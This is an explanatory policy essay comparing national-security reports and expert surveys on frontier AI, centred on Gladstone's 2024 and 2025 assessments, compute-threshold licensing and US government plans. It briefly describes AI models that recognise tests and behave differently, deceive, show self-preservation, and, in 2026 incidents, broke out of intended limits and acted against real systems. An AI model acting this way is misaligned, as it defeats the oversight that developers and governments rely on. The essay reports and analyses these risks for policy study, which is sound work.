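# Frontier AI policy: national-security recommendations and the priorities of catastrophic-risk experts

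## The two bodies of advice and how they can be compared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and those that developers are about to build. A few companies build these models, and two groups give governments much of the advice on what to do about them. Security-oriented authors work in think tanks, in government bodies or under government contract, and start from concerns about theft, weapons and rivalry with China. Catastrophic-risk experts work mostly in universities, nonprofit institutes and AI companies. They start from catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass death or comparable damage, up to human extinction, and especially the possibility that people lose control of an AI system.

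### Who writes, and for whom

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) is typical of the national-security advice. The authors' company, Gladstone AI, prepared this action plan for review by the US State Department, though it carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' alone. All its recommendations are for government: new offices, supply-chain controls, a regulatory agency and treaties. The expert survey *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) is typical of the advice from catastrophic-risk experts. In it, 51 specialists judged 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

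People move easily between the groups. Jason Matheny is president of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has praised his earlier work at IARPA (the research agency of the US intelligence services), at a security think tank and in the White House. Matheny and Luke Muehlhauser are among the named respondents to the 2023 survey, alongside staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and recommended a $2.5 million gift to RAND for Matheny to spend at his discretion.

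Muehlhauser also investigated a much larger grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the funder recommended $55 million over five years, in January 2019, to launch the centre (CSET) as a think tank on security and new technology. It filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Under the same heading, it recommended $4.8 million over three years for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, and it gave a further $6 million to RAND, which Matheny allocated to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

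How much such money matters depends on the recipient. It paid for CSET's founding but is a small part of RAND's overall budget. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year, of which about $185 million came from the Air Force, the Army, the Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies. On the same page, RAND thanks Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing donor to AI safety work, and a fund that gave on Coefficient Giving's recommendation.

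A third case is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 national security practitioners, 87 percent of whom serve or have served in the US government. It was conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Two of its four authors come from the Forecasting Research Institute. The lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is also a listed co-author of a study from the catastrophic-risk side. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk, many of whom then signed the paper.

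None of this shows that a funder dictated a finding, and both IST and RAND state that their supporters do not. But if a RAND report and a survey of safety researchers both favour an idea, a reader who treats them as two independent verdicts is probably counting some of the same people or money twice. Disagreement is more informative because it persists despite these shared ties.

Subject matter doesn't separate the groups cleanly either. Gladstone's plan gives loss of control the same weight as weapons. CNAS republished a commentary, The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which urges precautions in case an AI smarter than people escapes its controls. Conversely, when Saeri and colleagues asked their panel for its top three concerns, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks. The two bodies of advice differ instead in the form of the document and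 its intended audience. A security-oriented report treats frontier AI mainly as a matter of national security and addresses its recommendations to government. An expert ranking orders risks or safeguards based on a survey of specialists in AI safety, governance or risk. IST's survey is unusually useful for comparison because it put a questionnaire, the method behind expert rankings, to security people.

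### Models, weights and the ways they do harm

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Training a model gives its developer a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable hardware can run the model, and can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers and never hold the weights, so the developer can refuse a request or close an account.

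Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under 10^25. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

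Suppose a company has trained a model with considerable knowledge of virology. It is misuse if a customer gets the model to help with a weapon, and theft if a foreign intelligence service copies the weights. If a hospital relies on the model and it recommends a fatal dose, that is an accident, because nobody meant harm and staff can still switch the system off. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

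The safeguards differ by threat. Filters and customer checks work against misuse but do nothing once a thief has the weights. Locked-down servers protect against theft but are little help if the danger is the model's own behavior inside the company.

Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and place loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. They give theft no heading of its own, which is reasonable, because a stolen model harms nobody until someone uses it. A security analyst would still rank theft near the top, because it gives a rival an American asset. Harris and colleagues worry about a model being stolen and then used against US interests.

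The term "loss of control" has several meanings. Harris and colleagues reserve it for an AI so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), written for policymakers, distinguishes two degrees. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The term also has a looser, everyday use. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models had broken out of their intended limits and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili describes these incidents as involving loss of control in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, but they would not qualify under the definition Harris and colleagues use.

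The two studies also define catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues count more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about an event that kills more than 10 million people. A financial crash with no deaths could meet the first definition but not the second, so the studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

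### Advice to governments, advice to companies

The main obstacle to comparison is that the advice is meant for different actors, a more basic problem than differing definitions. Security-oriented authors tell governments what to do, while most expert surveys have been about what companies should do. A measure can therefore have strong support in one body of evidence and be missing from the other because nobody raised it.

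Gladstone's recommendations include export controls (laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad) on the advanced AI supply chain. They also include a federal agency with the power to license AI development, which means that a developer could not train or release a model without government permission. Neither idea is among the 50 statements in the 2023 survey. The closest statements are that labs should register large training runs with "an appropriate state actor" and should notify one before deployment. Both would have labs inform a government without giving it the power to block training or deployment. The survey therefore does not show whether respondents supported or opposed export controls or licensing, and their strong support for safety testing in general should not be counted as support for licensing.

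The survey, in turn, covers matters of company management that a report on national security can easily leave out. Its respondents approved of each company having a chief risk officer and a risk committee on its board.

Some measures have a version for labs and a version for governments. Survey respondents agreed that labs should protect themselves against espionage and should eventually match the information security of intelligence agencies. A government can pursue the same goal through rules, intelligence sharing or funding. The respondents' agreement shows support for the goal but not necessarily for government action, since someone who thinks a company should guard its model weights well may still doubt that a federal department should tell it how.

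Saeri and colleagues partly close the gap by asking who is responsible for dealing with each risk. For most risks, their panel assigned high responsibility both to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is good evidence that AI risk specialists see a public duty to address these risks. The researchers did not ask which safeguards would work or which ones anyone should adopt, so their results don't show what that duty consists of.

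### Endorsing, ranking and enacting

Endorsing a measure means saying that someone should carry it out, ranking it means putting it ahead of something else, and enacting it means that a government makes it binding. People arguing about AI policy often confuse these, usually by treating an endorsement as a ranking.

The 2023 survey asked respondents how much they agreed with each of 50 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average was positive for all 50, and the organisers suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement. People rank the statements by their averages, but respondents never had to give up one measure to get another.

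Groups can agree on which measures are worthwhile but disagree on which matter most, as an invented example shows. Two groups consider guarding model weights and testing models before release, each of which costs $100 million. The first group thinks that guarding weights would cut the chance of a disaster by 0.6 percentage points and testing would cut it by 0.2. The second group's estimates are the reverse. Both groups think any cut above 0.1 points is worth $100 million, so a survey that asked whether each measure should go ahead would find complete consensus. But if each group had only $100 million to spend, the first would spend it all on guarding weights and the second would spend it all on testing. Averaging the two groups' estimates would also hide this disagreement, because both measures would score 0.4 even though neither group thinks they are equally effective.

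The disagreement would disappear if $200 million were available. Priorities matter only when a resource such as money, skilled staff or time in Congress is scarce, or when two measures conflict, as speeding up and slowing down do.

Actual survey answers show similar gaps. In IST's survey, 87 percent of respondents thought that AI can infer sensitive information from public or commercial data, but only 6 percent put this among their top three threats. In Saeri and colleagues' study, overreliance on AI came eighth when the panel picked its top concerns but twentieth when specialists scored severity. Part of that difference may come from who answered, since every expert chose top concerns from the full list but scored severity only for risks within their own expertise.

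Expert support for a measure is a poor guide to whether it will be enacted. Of the 42 people who answered IST's cybersecurity questions, 93 percent favoured mandatory regulation of AI's cyber risks. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that respondents split over its form, with about a quarter wanting federal requirements across all sectors, 31 percent wanting rules sector by sector and 36 percent wanting a mixture. That split matters because a legislature has to pass one particular bill. IST adds that the consensus in its anonymous answers has not led to broad public calls for regulation. A government may also enact a rule for commercial or diplomatic reasons, even if no panel of experts put that rule first.

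### What each kind of evidence can show

Gladstone's plan is based largely on conversations over thirteen months with more than two hundred people from three governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and the frontier developers. Interviews are almost the only way to learn what insiders fear but will not publish. However, they cannot show what share of engineers holds a view, because the interviewer chose whom to see. Outsiders can also seldom check an anonymous remark.

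Document analysis is easier to check. Bengio and colleagues reviewed the published research with guidance from more than 100 experts. They make no policy recommendations, so a reader can accept their account of the evidence and still favour any of the disputed measures. But document analysis lags behind the technology, because models improve faster than studies of them appear, and it misses some of the most relevant facts, which companies keep to themselves.

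Surveys measure what respondents think and how much their opinions vary, but they don't establish whether those opinions are right or whether the sample represents anyone else. The organisers of the 2023 survey invited 92 people and conceded that their list probably leaned towards experts they knew. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which participants answer, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise, here over three rounds in late 2025. That removes some misunderstandings but doesn't correct for self-selection, and the researchers warn that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. The date of a survey also matters. IST stopped collecting answers on July 15, 2026, just before the summer's break-ins came to light.

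The best evidence on protecting model weights comes from security engineering. Specialists list the ways an attacker could reach the weights, work out what it would take to block each one, and can test the result by hiring people to try to break in. This work can show that a given defence fails against a given attacker, but not whether that attacker will try to steal the weights or how much a rival would gain from the theft.

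For chip controls, trade and enforcement records such as licences, shipments and prosecutions show what people did. That makes them better evidence than a forecast, although prosecutions cover only the smugglers who were caught. When a government holds back a model or imposes conditions on it, observers can also learn things they could not learn from a questionnaire, such as which legal powers the government uses and how the company responds. But that is a single case, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention.

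The choice between racing and restraint depends most on strategic theory, which is reasoning about what rivals will do given what each wants and expects of the others. Saeri and colleagues use a simple form of it when they argue that a developer who slows down for safety bears the whole burden while society at large gets the benefit. The logic is sound if the payoffs are as described. Under different assumptions about how far behind the nearest competitor is, or how dangerous the technology is to whoever wins, the same reasoning can lead to the opposite conclusion.

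## The Gladstone assessments of 2024 and 2025

Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs US officials, has written two long assessments of frontier AI. The first, the 2024 action plan *Defense in Depth*, proposed slowing frontier development by law. The second, from April 2025, covers what the United States would need if it tried to build superintelligence (AI significantly more capable than people at all tasks) before China. Loss of control is a central worry in both, but they lead to very different policies.

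### How the action plan came about

Jeremie and Edouard Harris ran AI start-ups before they moved into policy. In VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, they trace their alarm to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which convinced them that larger models would keep getting more capable. They began briefing officials in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many of those officials agreed the risks were significant but said another team was responsible. The exception was the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it handled. Gladstone won the $250,000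 contract and delivered a 247-page report on February 26, 2024.

One bureau wanted advice, but the plan's disclaimer makes clear that this did not amount to the government adopting it. The State Department did not answer TIME's questions about the report or about the decision it was supposed to inform. By the time the plan became public in March, its third author, Mark Beall, had left Gladstone to start a political action committee that aimed to pass AI safety legislation that year.

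In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris says the authors talked to more than two hundred people, chosen to cover every main informed view, including those of sceptics of AI risk. At the top labs, they spoke to executives as well as policy, safety and capabilities staff. They also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction tried to find flaws in the analysis and recommendations. This method is better than talking only to worried safety researchers. But the authors did not tally the answers, so readers can't tell whether the insiders who thought their lab unprepared for loss of control were three people in two hundred or most of those who work on the problem.

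Gladstone asked several people at frontier labs how likely it was that AI would have "global and irreversible" effects during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. The year passed without an obvious catastrophe, but that barely tests the estimates, since even the most worried respondent saw an 80 percent chance of no such effects. The wording is also loose enough that AI swinging a national election might count.

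Outsiders can check some of the other claims. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a later account of this first investigation, Harris and Harris (2025) write that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, according to lab insiders. One insider described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Harris and Harris call the insiders' concerns justified and cite public cases, such as phishing attacks on OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer who passed trade secrets to Chinese firms, and hackers who obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key. These cases show that China wants American AI secrets and has obtained some, but none of them is a theft of a frontier model's weights. The insiders may have known of thefts that nobody has made public, or they may have been repeating what everyone at the lab assumed.

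### The five lines of effort

The plan has five parts, or "lines of effort". Harris and colleagues put emergency controls first because they think AI is advancing too fast for ordinary policymaking. The government would then use the time gained to build expertise, create a permanent regulator and negotiate a treaty.

The first line of effort is a set of interim safeguards that the executive branch would put in place within one to three years. An AI Observatory would keep the government up to date on frontier AI development. Developers would have to follow provisional safety and security rules, overseen by an interagency task force. One possible legal basis is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry, although the authors concede that it might not authorize such rules. The government would also tighten controls on the supply chain of chips,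 cloud computing and models. For example, according to TIME, chip export licences could depend on built-in technology that shows whether the chips are being used for a large training run. The authors accept that heavy-handed controls could strengthen foreign chipmakers and so weaken American influence over the supply chain.

The plan's second line, preparedness, consists of working groups, training for officials, an agreed list of warning signs and contingency plans for particular scenarios. This is the least contentious part of the plan. It also affects the licensing scheme, because how much warning contingency planners need would help determine how strict the limits on developers had to be.

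The third line is federal money for safety research and for developing standards. The research would include alignment, meaning methods for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, with a focus on methods that would still work on AGI. Some of the research can use public models, while some needs access to companies' best systems or has to be classified. Gladstone warns that testing cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently. This is a problem for Gladstone's own proposal, since a licensing agency would have to rely on such tests.

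Under the fourth line, Congress would create the licensing agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), and give it the power to write rules as well. Developers would need a licence above one compute threshold, and training above a higher one would be illegal. According to TIME, the report also urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violations. Developers would have a duty of care to prevent harm and keep their weights secure, with civil liability if they failed and criminal penalties for the most serious breaches. In an emergency, the government could suspend licences or impose a general moratorium, and companies could sue for their losses if the action proved unjustified.

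The fifth line extends these rules abroad. The United States would build agreement on the risks, write safeguards into international law and help to set up an International AI Agency to verify compliance. It would also run a supply-chain control regime with its allies. These two efforts conflict, because restricting advanced chips to allies gives China a reason to stay out of the treaty. The plan has little on how to persuade China to join or what to do if it refused.

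### The breakout timeline and the compute tiers

In nuclear arms control, "breakout" time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Harris and colleagues adapt the idea to AI, defining the breakout timeline as the time an actor would need to train from scratch a system equal to the current state of the art. Under worst-case assumptions, the plan's example regime aims for a timeline of 18 months for an equivalent of GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model.

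In its simplest form, the timeline is the compute needed for training divided by the speed of the actor's hardware. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and 18 months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds. To keep an actor from reaching GPT-4 in under 18 months, a regulator would have to hold its hardware below roughly 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second at 40 percent of its rated speed, so the limit is about 1,100 chips. This is a simplified illustration, not a calculation from the plan. By comparison, Meta expected to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

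If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, the same 1,100 chips would do the job in under two months, and a regulator would have to lower the limit to about 110 chips to restore the 18 months. The breakout timeline is useful because it gives planners a quantity to debate instead of a vague demand for caution. But it depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which regulators cannot control or easily observe.

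The illustrative tiers apply this reasoning to individual models. Tier 1 covers models below 10^23 FLOP, which developers would be largely free to pursue. Tier 2 runs from 10^23 to 10^24. Tier 3 runs from 10^24 to 10^25 and is for models whose leak would be irreversible and could create significant national security risks. A Tier 2 model that scored 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, would move up to Tier 3. Tier 4 starts at 10^25 and is for models that the scheme treats as too dangerous to develop for now, because people might lose control of them.

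GPT-4, trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is more than twice the threshold for Tier 4, the banned tier, and had been on sale for a year when the plan came out. Its predecessor GPT-3.5 falls in Tier 3, as does the previous section's hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, which at 9 × 10^24 FLOP is just below the ban. TIME described the example differently, with the ban beginning just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. That version would hold the frontier at its existing level, whereas the tier chart would put the limit below it.

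Edouard Harris later corrected readers who took the numbers as proposals. Replying to a review of the plan on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that every threshold was "solely" an example of how a regulator could calculate consistent licensing thresholds from the plan's principles, and that any specific figure might soon be out of date. His account fits the executive summary, which leaves the thresholds to regulators. But under the assumptions chosen for the example, the plan's principles lead to a ban on training models like one that millions of people were already using. A critic who finds that absurd has a reason to question the principles or the assumptions as well as the figures.

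### Objections and replies

The plan's first readers in the AI safety community liked it. *AI Safety Action Plan*, a LessWrong post from the day the plan was released, called it "pretty great", though the writer had only skimmed the full text. The thresholds drew more criticism, including from people who agreed with the plan about the dangers and approved of a tiered system. Some of them would have set the ban at 10^27 FLOP or higher.

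The disagreement is partly about what a compute threshold is for. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. A ban needs much better evidence that compute predicts danger, because banning a harmless model keeps everyone from using it, while scrutinizing one only takes some of the developer's time and money. Lawmakers have so far used thresholds only for scrutiny. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the first threshold in force came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked, and the European Union adopted its own in 2024.

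Developers have since trained many models well above 10^25 FLOP, and none has escaped all human efforts to contain it. That threshold was therefore too low as an estimate of where loss of control begins. Harris and colleagues could fairly answer that they wanted a wide margin of safety, which can be worth having even if nothing goes wrong. But they would then have to show that the margin was worth giving up what it would have ruled out, including nearly everything people have used frontier AI for since 2023.

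A fixed compute limit can also become too high, because developers get more capability from each unit of compute as algorithms improve. A legal ceiling would give them a strong incentive to speed up that improvement. According to TIME, the report warned that controlling compute could eventually become an impractical way to contain advanced AI, and suggested that the new agency explore blocking the publication of research on more efficient algorithms. It conceded that this might harm the US industry and prove unworkable.

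On competitiveness, they reply that the rules would not affect most American AI companies, and that some burden is unavoidable if companies are to stop imposing catastrophic risks on everyone else. They add that strict security helps the United States because a rival who can steal a model doesn't need to build one. This last argument is the strongest, but it supports only the security rules and not a ban on training, which would hold back American developers whether or not anyone was stealing from them.

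The plan responds less fully to the fear that regulation will fail. Legislatures change bills before passing them, agencies are slow to revise their rules, and large companies learn to use licensing against smaller competitors. Harris and colleagues list excessive regulation among the dangers and recommend flexible rules. In the 2025 report, the Harris brothers address a related suspicion that the labs talk about loss of control to win regulation that suits them. Among 12 current or former lab researchers, they found no noticeable difference between the views of those with and without a financial interest in a lab. This is some evidence that the researchers are sincere, though the sample is tiny. A licensing agency staffed by sincere people could still end up protecting the incumbents.

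Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made a more practical objection, telling TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to outlaw training runs "absent some kind of exogenous shock" and that a US ban on open-weight models might simply move the work to Europe. He was right about Congress, which has not created FAISA or anything like it, but the government has intervened by other means. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria.

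### The 2025 report on a superintelligence project

A congressional commission on US-China relations formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI in 2024, and Washington was discussing the idea by the time Gladstone published its second assessment. Harris and Harris spent a year investigating what such a project would need and how it could fail. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers, data-centre builders and lab researchers. The public version of the report is heavily redacted. Perrigo notes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the report does not advocate for or against a project, despite its hawkish tone.

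Its most striking finding is that a large AI data centre could be sabotaged cheaply. In November 2024, the authors toured one with former special forces operators, who quickly identified ways to disable it. One attack would cost $20,000 to $30,000 and could knock out a facility worth $2 billion. The centre's own security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. That estimate is more credible than the same figure from a consultant, because the security lead had good reason to play down the damage. The authors withheld the method, so outsiders can't check that it would work. Fixing the vulnerability would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. The authors also told Perrigo about a real attack on a component of a similar data centre, which would have shut the centre down for months if it had succeeded.

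The authors are equally concerned about where data-centre parts come from. Most transformer substations contain Chinese components that an attacker could use for sabotage, and some parts have no supplier outside China. Another weak point is the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server even when the server is off and can read its most basic software. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of them, and the authors assume that Chinese intelligence is already targeting it. They also predict that China will delay shipments of transformers and generators to American data centres in a way that looks like ordinary shortages. The prediction is plausible but hard to test, because a worldwide boom in data-centre construction would cause the same delays.

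In their section on insiders, Harris and Harris say that Chinese intelligence services pressure researchers, including US citizens of Chinese origin, through relatives and assets in China. One senior researcher told them that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high proportion were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris admit that the labs therefore can't remove the risk without losing many of the people who make them good. Secrets can also leak through conversation, since some algorithmic ideas, according to researchers they interviewed, could make training ten times more efficient and take only ten minutes to explain.

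Gladstone concludes that every US frontier lab is "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. It bases this on a former defence official's assessment, statements from other security professionals and the evident weakness of the labs' defences. For example, a former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights, and said that management left them unfixed for months. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims appeared outdated. Weak defences and a capable, motivated opponent make penetration likely, but they don't show that anyone has caught a spy in each lab, so readers have to take "almost certainly" largely on trust.

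The authors take loss of control at least as seriously as they did in 2024. When they asked those 12 lab researchers how likely people were to lose control of a superintelligence, the usual answers ranged from 10 to 80 percent. That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but hardly any of the alignment researchers they talked to privately went below 10 percent. Even a 10 percent risk is high for a project meant to make the country safer.

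Gladstone recommends three steps to gain a lasting lead. The United States should actively delay China's progress, including through offensive operations whose details are redacted. It should also secure its own labs, and only then push ahead towards a superintelligence it can control, because until the labs are secure, American advances may help China first. Gladstone acknowledges that sabotaging a rival's projects could lead to escalation, but argues that building what looks like a superweapon is provocative anyway, even if a private company does it.

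A project of this kind would need a new data centre, far from any city and designed for security from the start. Former operators would look for weaknesses in the plans before construction began. Manufacturing of key parts would move to the United States, gas turbines would supply the power, and the president would exempt the site from some environmental reviews. A faster and more thorough vetting process would replace ordinary security clearances. The Department of Energy would supervise, companies would do most of the technical work, and private investors would fund the AI itself in return for a share of the profits. The government would pay for security, AI control research and oversight.

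Other recommendations make sense without a national project. Intelligence agencies could tell the labs about the threats they face, the National Security Agency could help test the labs' defences, and officials could talk directly to technical researchers, with legal protection for whistleblowers. These are the easiest parts of the report to accept because they would be worth doing even if superintelligence were decades away.

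The authors told Perrigo that an unredacted version had circulated inside the White House, which did not respond to his request for comment. Greg Allen, who had been very doubtful about the training ban, was much more sympathetic this time. He agreed that Chinese intelligence services badly outmatch the defences of American AI companies. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, read the long list of vulnerabilities as a warning in the episode *Securing Superintelligence*. He concluded, though the authors had not, that if a secure project would need that much surveillance and concentrated power, the United States should try to rebuild trust with China instead, even if the attempt was unlikely to succeed.

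### From a licensing agency to a secured lead

Both reports propose ways to gain time. The 2024 report would limit everyone who trains frontier models, including American companies. The 2025 report relies instead on a lead over China, and its limits fall mainly on China. It omits FAISA, the liability regime and the international agency. Harris and colleagues warned of an AGI arms race in 2024, and a year later Harris and Harris write that the race has already begun. They dismiss cooperation with China or Russia under current conditions because no national security professional they had spoken to took it seriously.

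In 2025 the authors still think that commercial pressure makes the labs neglect safety and security, and they still regard chips as the best point of leverage. They now propose a stricter rule for chipmakers and their suppliers, who would sell only to approved customers rather than to anyone not on a blacklist. They also remain interested in chips that can report how people are using them. In 2024 they proposed such chips to help enforce a treaty, but they now treat them as a condition for negotiating one and think they are years away.

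The choice of interviewees probably explains part of the shift. The first investigation drew on AI safety organisations, civil society groups and officials from three governments, while the second relied heavily on special forces operators and intelligence professionals. People who have spent their careers working against China are unlikely to recommend a treaty with it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though they may well be right. Politics had also changed. By the time Harris and Harris visited dozens of congressional offices to find out what ideas lawmakers would consider, the new president had already revoked his predecessor's order on AI.

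Jeremie Harris gives a more principled explanation on The Cognitive Revolution. He calls the problem "overconstrained" because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and nobody can strike a verifiable deal with China. He says people who take one of these constraints seriously tend to ignore the other. The authors see a large lead as a way to deal with both, because it would give researchers time to solve the control problem before a rival caught up. They admit that pushing forward could do more harm than good if superintelligence came close before the tools to control it were ready.

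Someone would then have to stop the project in the middle of a race. The 2024 plan gave the power to stop work to a regulator outside the companies, backed by criminal law. The 2025 report gives it to the project's own leaders, with separate sign-offs for strategy, security and control, and a full-time official responsible for AI control. Many of the lab insiders whom Harris and Harris interviewed doubted that their own leaders would act on signs that a model was deceiving them, especially under pressure to release new capabilities, and a national project racing China would be under more pressure than any of those labs.

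## Think-tank and US government reports on frontier AI

Gladstone made loss of control a central concern in reports for national-security readers. Official documents on American AI policy give it little or no space, while several think tanks have written about it at length since 2025. Six reports published between 2021 and late 2026 show both approaches.

### A commission and a primer

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Its final report, published in March 2021, is more than 700 pages long and opens with a warning that America is unprepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI.

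The chapter on threats covers disinformation, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems and AI-assisted biology, all of which involve a hostile actor using AI or tampering with it. The commissioners also worried about AI failing without hostile interference, and gave a chapter to "justified confidence" in AI systems, largely because soldiers and officials won't rely on a system they don't trust. Their main request was a White House technology council led by the vice president. They also wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

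The commission finished its work twenty months before ChatGPT came out, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to have anticipated today's frontier models. Its view of AI as a contest with China that the government must organise itself to win has held up much better than its list of threats.

In June 2024, CNAS published *Catalyzing Crisis*, a primer on catastrophic risks from AI by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers. They trace these risks to new capabilities, technical safety problems, the use of AI inside complex systems such as nuclear command, and the conditions under which companies and countries develop AI. Loss of control fits mainly under technical safety problems and is not the central case in their account.

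They first recommend that companies, officials and journalists distinguish catastrophic risks from existential ones in their language. They also ask government departments to study the use of AI in high-stakes fields, call for better testing of general-purpose models, and want the United States to prepare for AI disasters that begin abroad. The advice on wording is sensible for bioweapons or a financial crash but works less well for loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook*'s "bounded" and "strict" degrees fall on opposite sides of that distinction, and the same failed safeguard could lead to either.

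### The White House AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. According to CSET, the 23-page plan was written by Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. They had 180 days to write it and could draw on more than 10,000 public responses. On the same day, President Trump signed executive orders on faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI technology, and ideological bias in the models the government buys. The orders are a fair guide to what the administration wanted soonest, and none concerns a catastrophic risk.

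The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in full from AGORA, begins with deregulation. Its first action is for the science office to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold back AI. Agencies that fund AI projects would also consider how heavily a state regulates AI before sending money there.

Near its end, America's AI Action Plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also warns that foreign AI might contain hidden backdoors, and that American companies might install it in critical infrastructure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests frontier models, would evaluate these risks together with the developers. The plan argues that because America leads in AI, the risks in its models are a preview of what its adversaries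 will soon have. On that reasoning, testing American models is partly a way to gather intelligence about rivals.

The plan includes several measures that someone worried about loss of control would want, although that risk is not on the list. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead a programme on AI control, robustness and interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output). Federal cyber responders would add AI failures to their playbooks. New standards would require data centres for military and intelligence work to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

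The plan's stated reason for the control research is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. A general and a safety researcher can want the same programme for different reasons, and that may be enough to get it funded. If the research failed, they would probably disagree about what to do. None of the plan's actions specifies when a developer or a military user would have to stop because control methods had fallen behind.

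Most of the plan's actions are to convene, publish, explore or encourage. One of the firmest would require institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises. CSET points out that the actions are only proposals and are limited to what federal agencies can do themselves. It also suggests that the plan was warmly received at first partly because it included many respondents' ideas. The plan is therefore a good record of what Washington could agree on in 2025, but it doesn't reliably show how its drafters would rank the dangers.

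### Preparing for an emergency

A week later, RAND published a report on loss of control, a danger the White House had left out. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It points to warning signs that researchers have already seen in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate.

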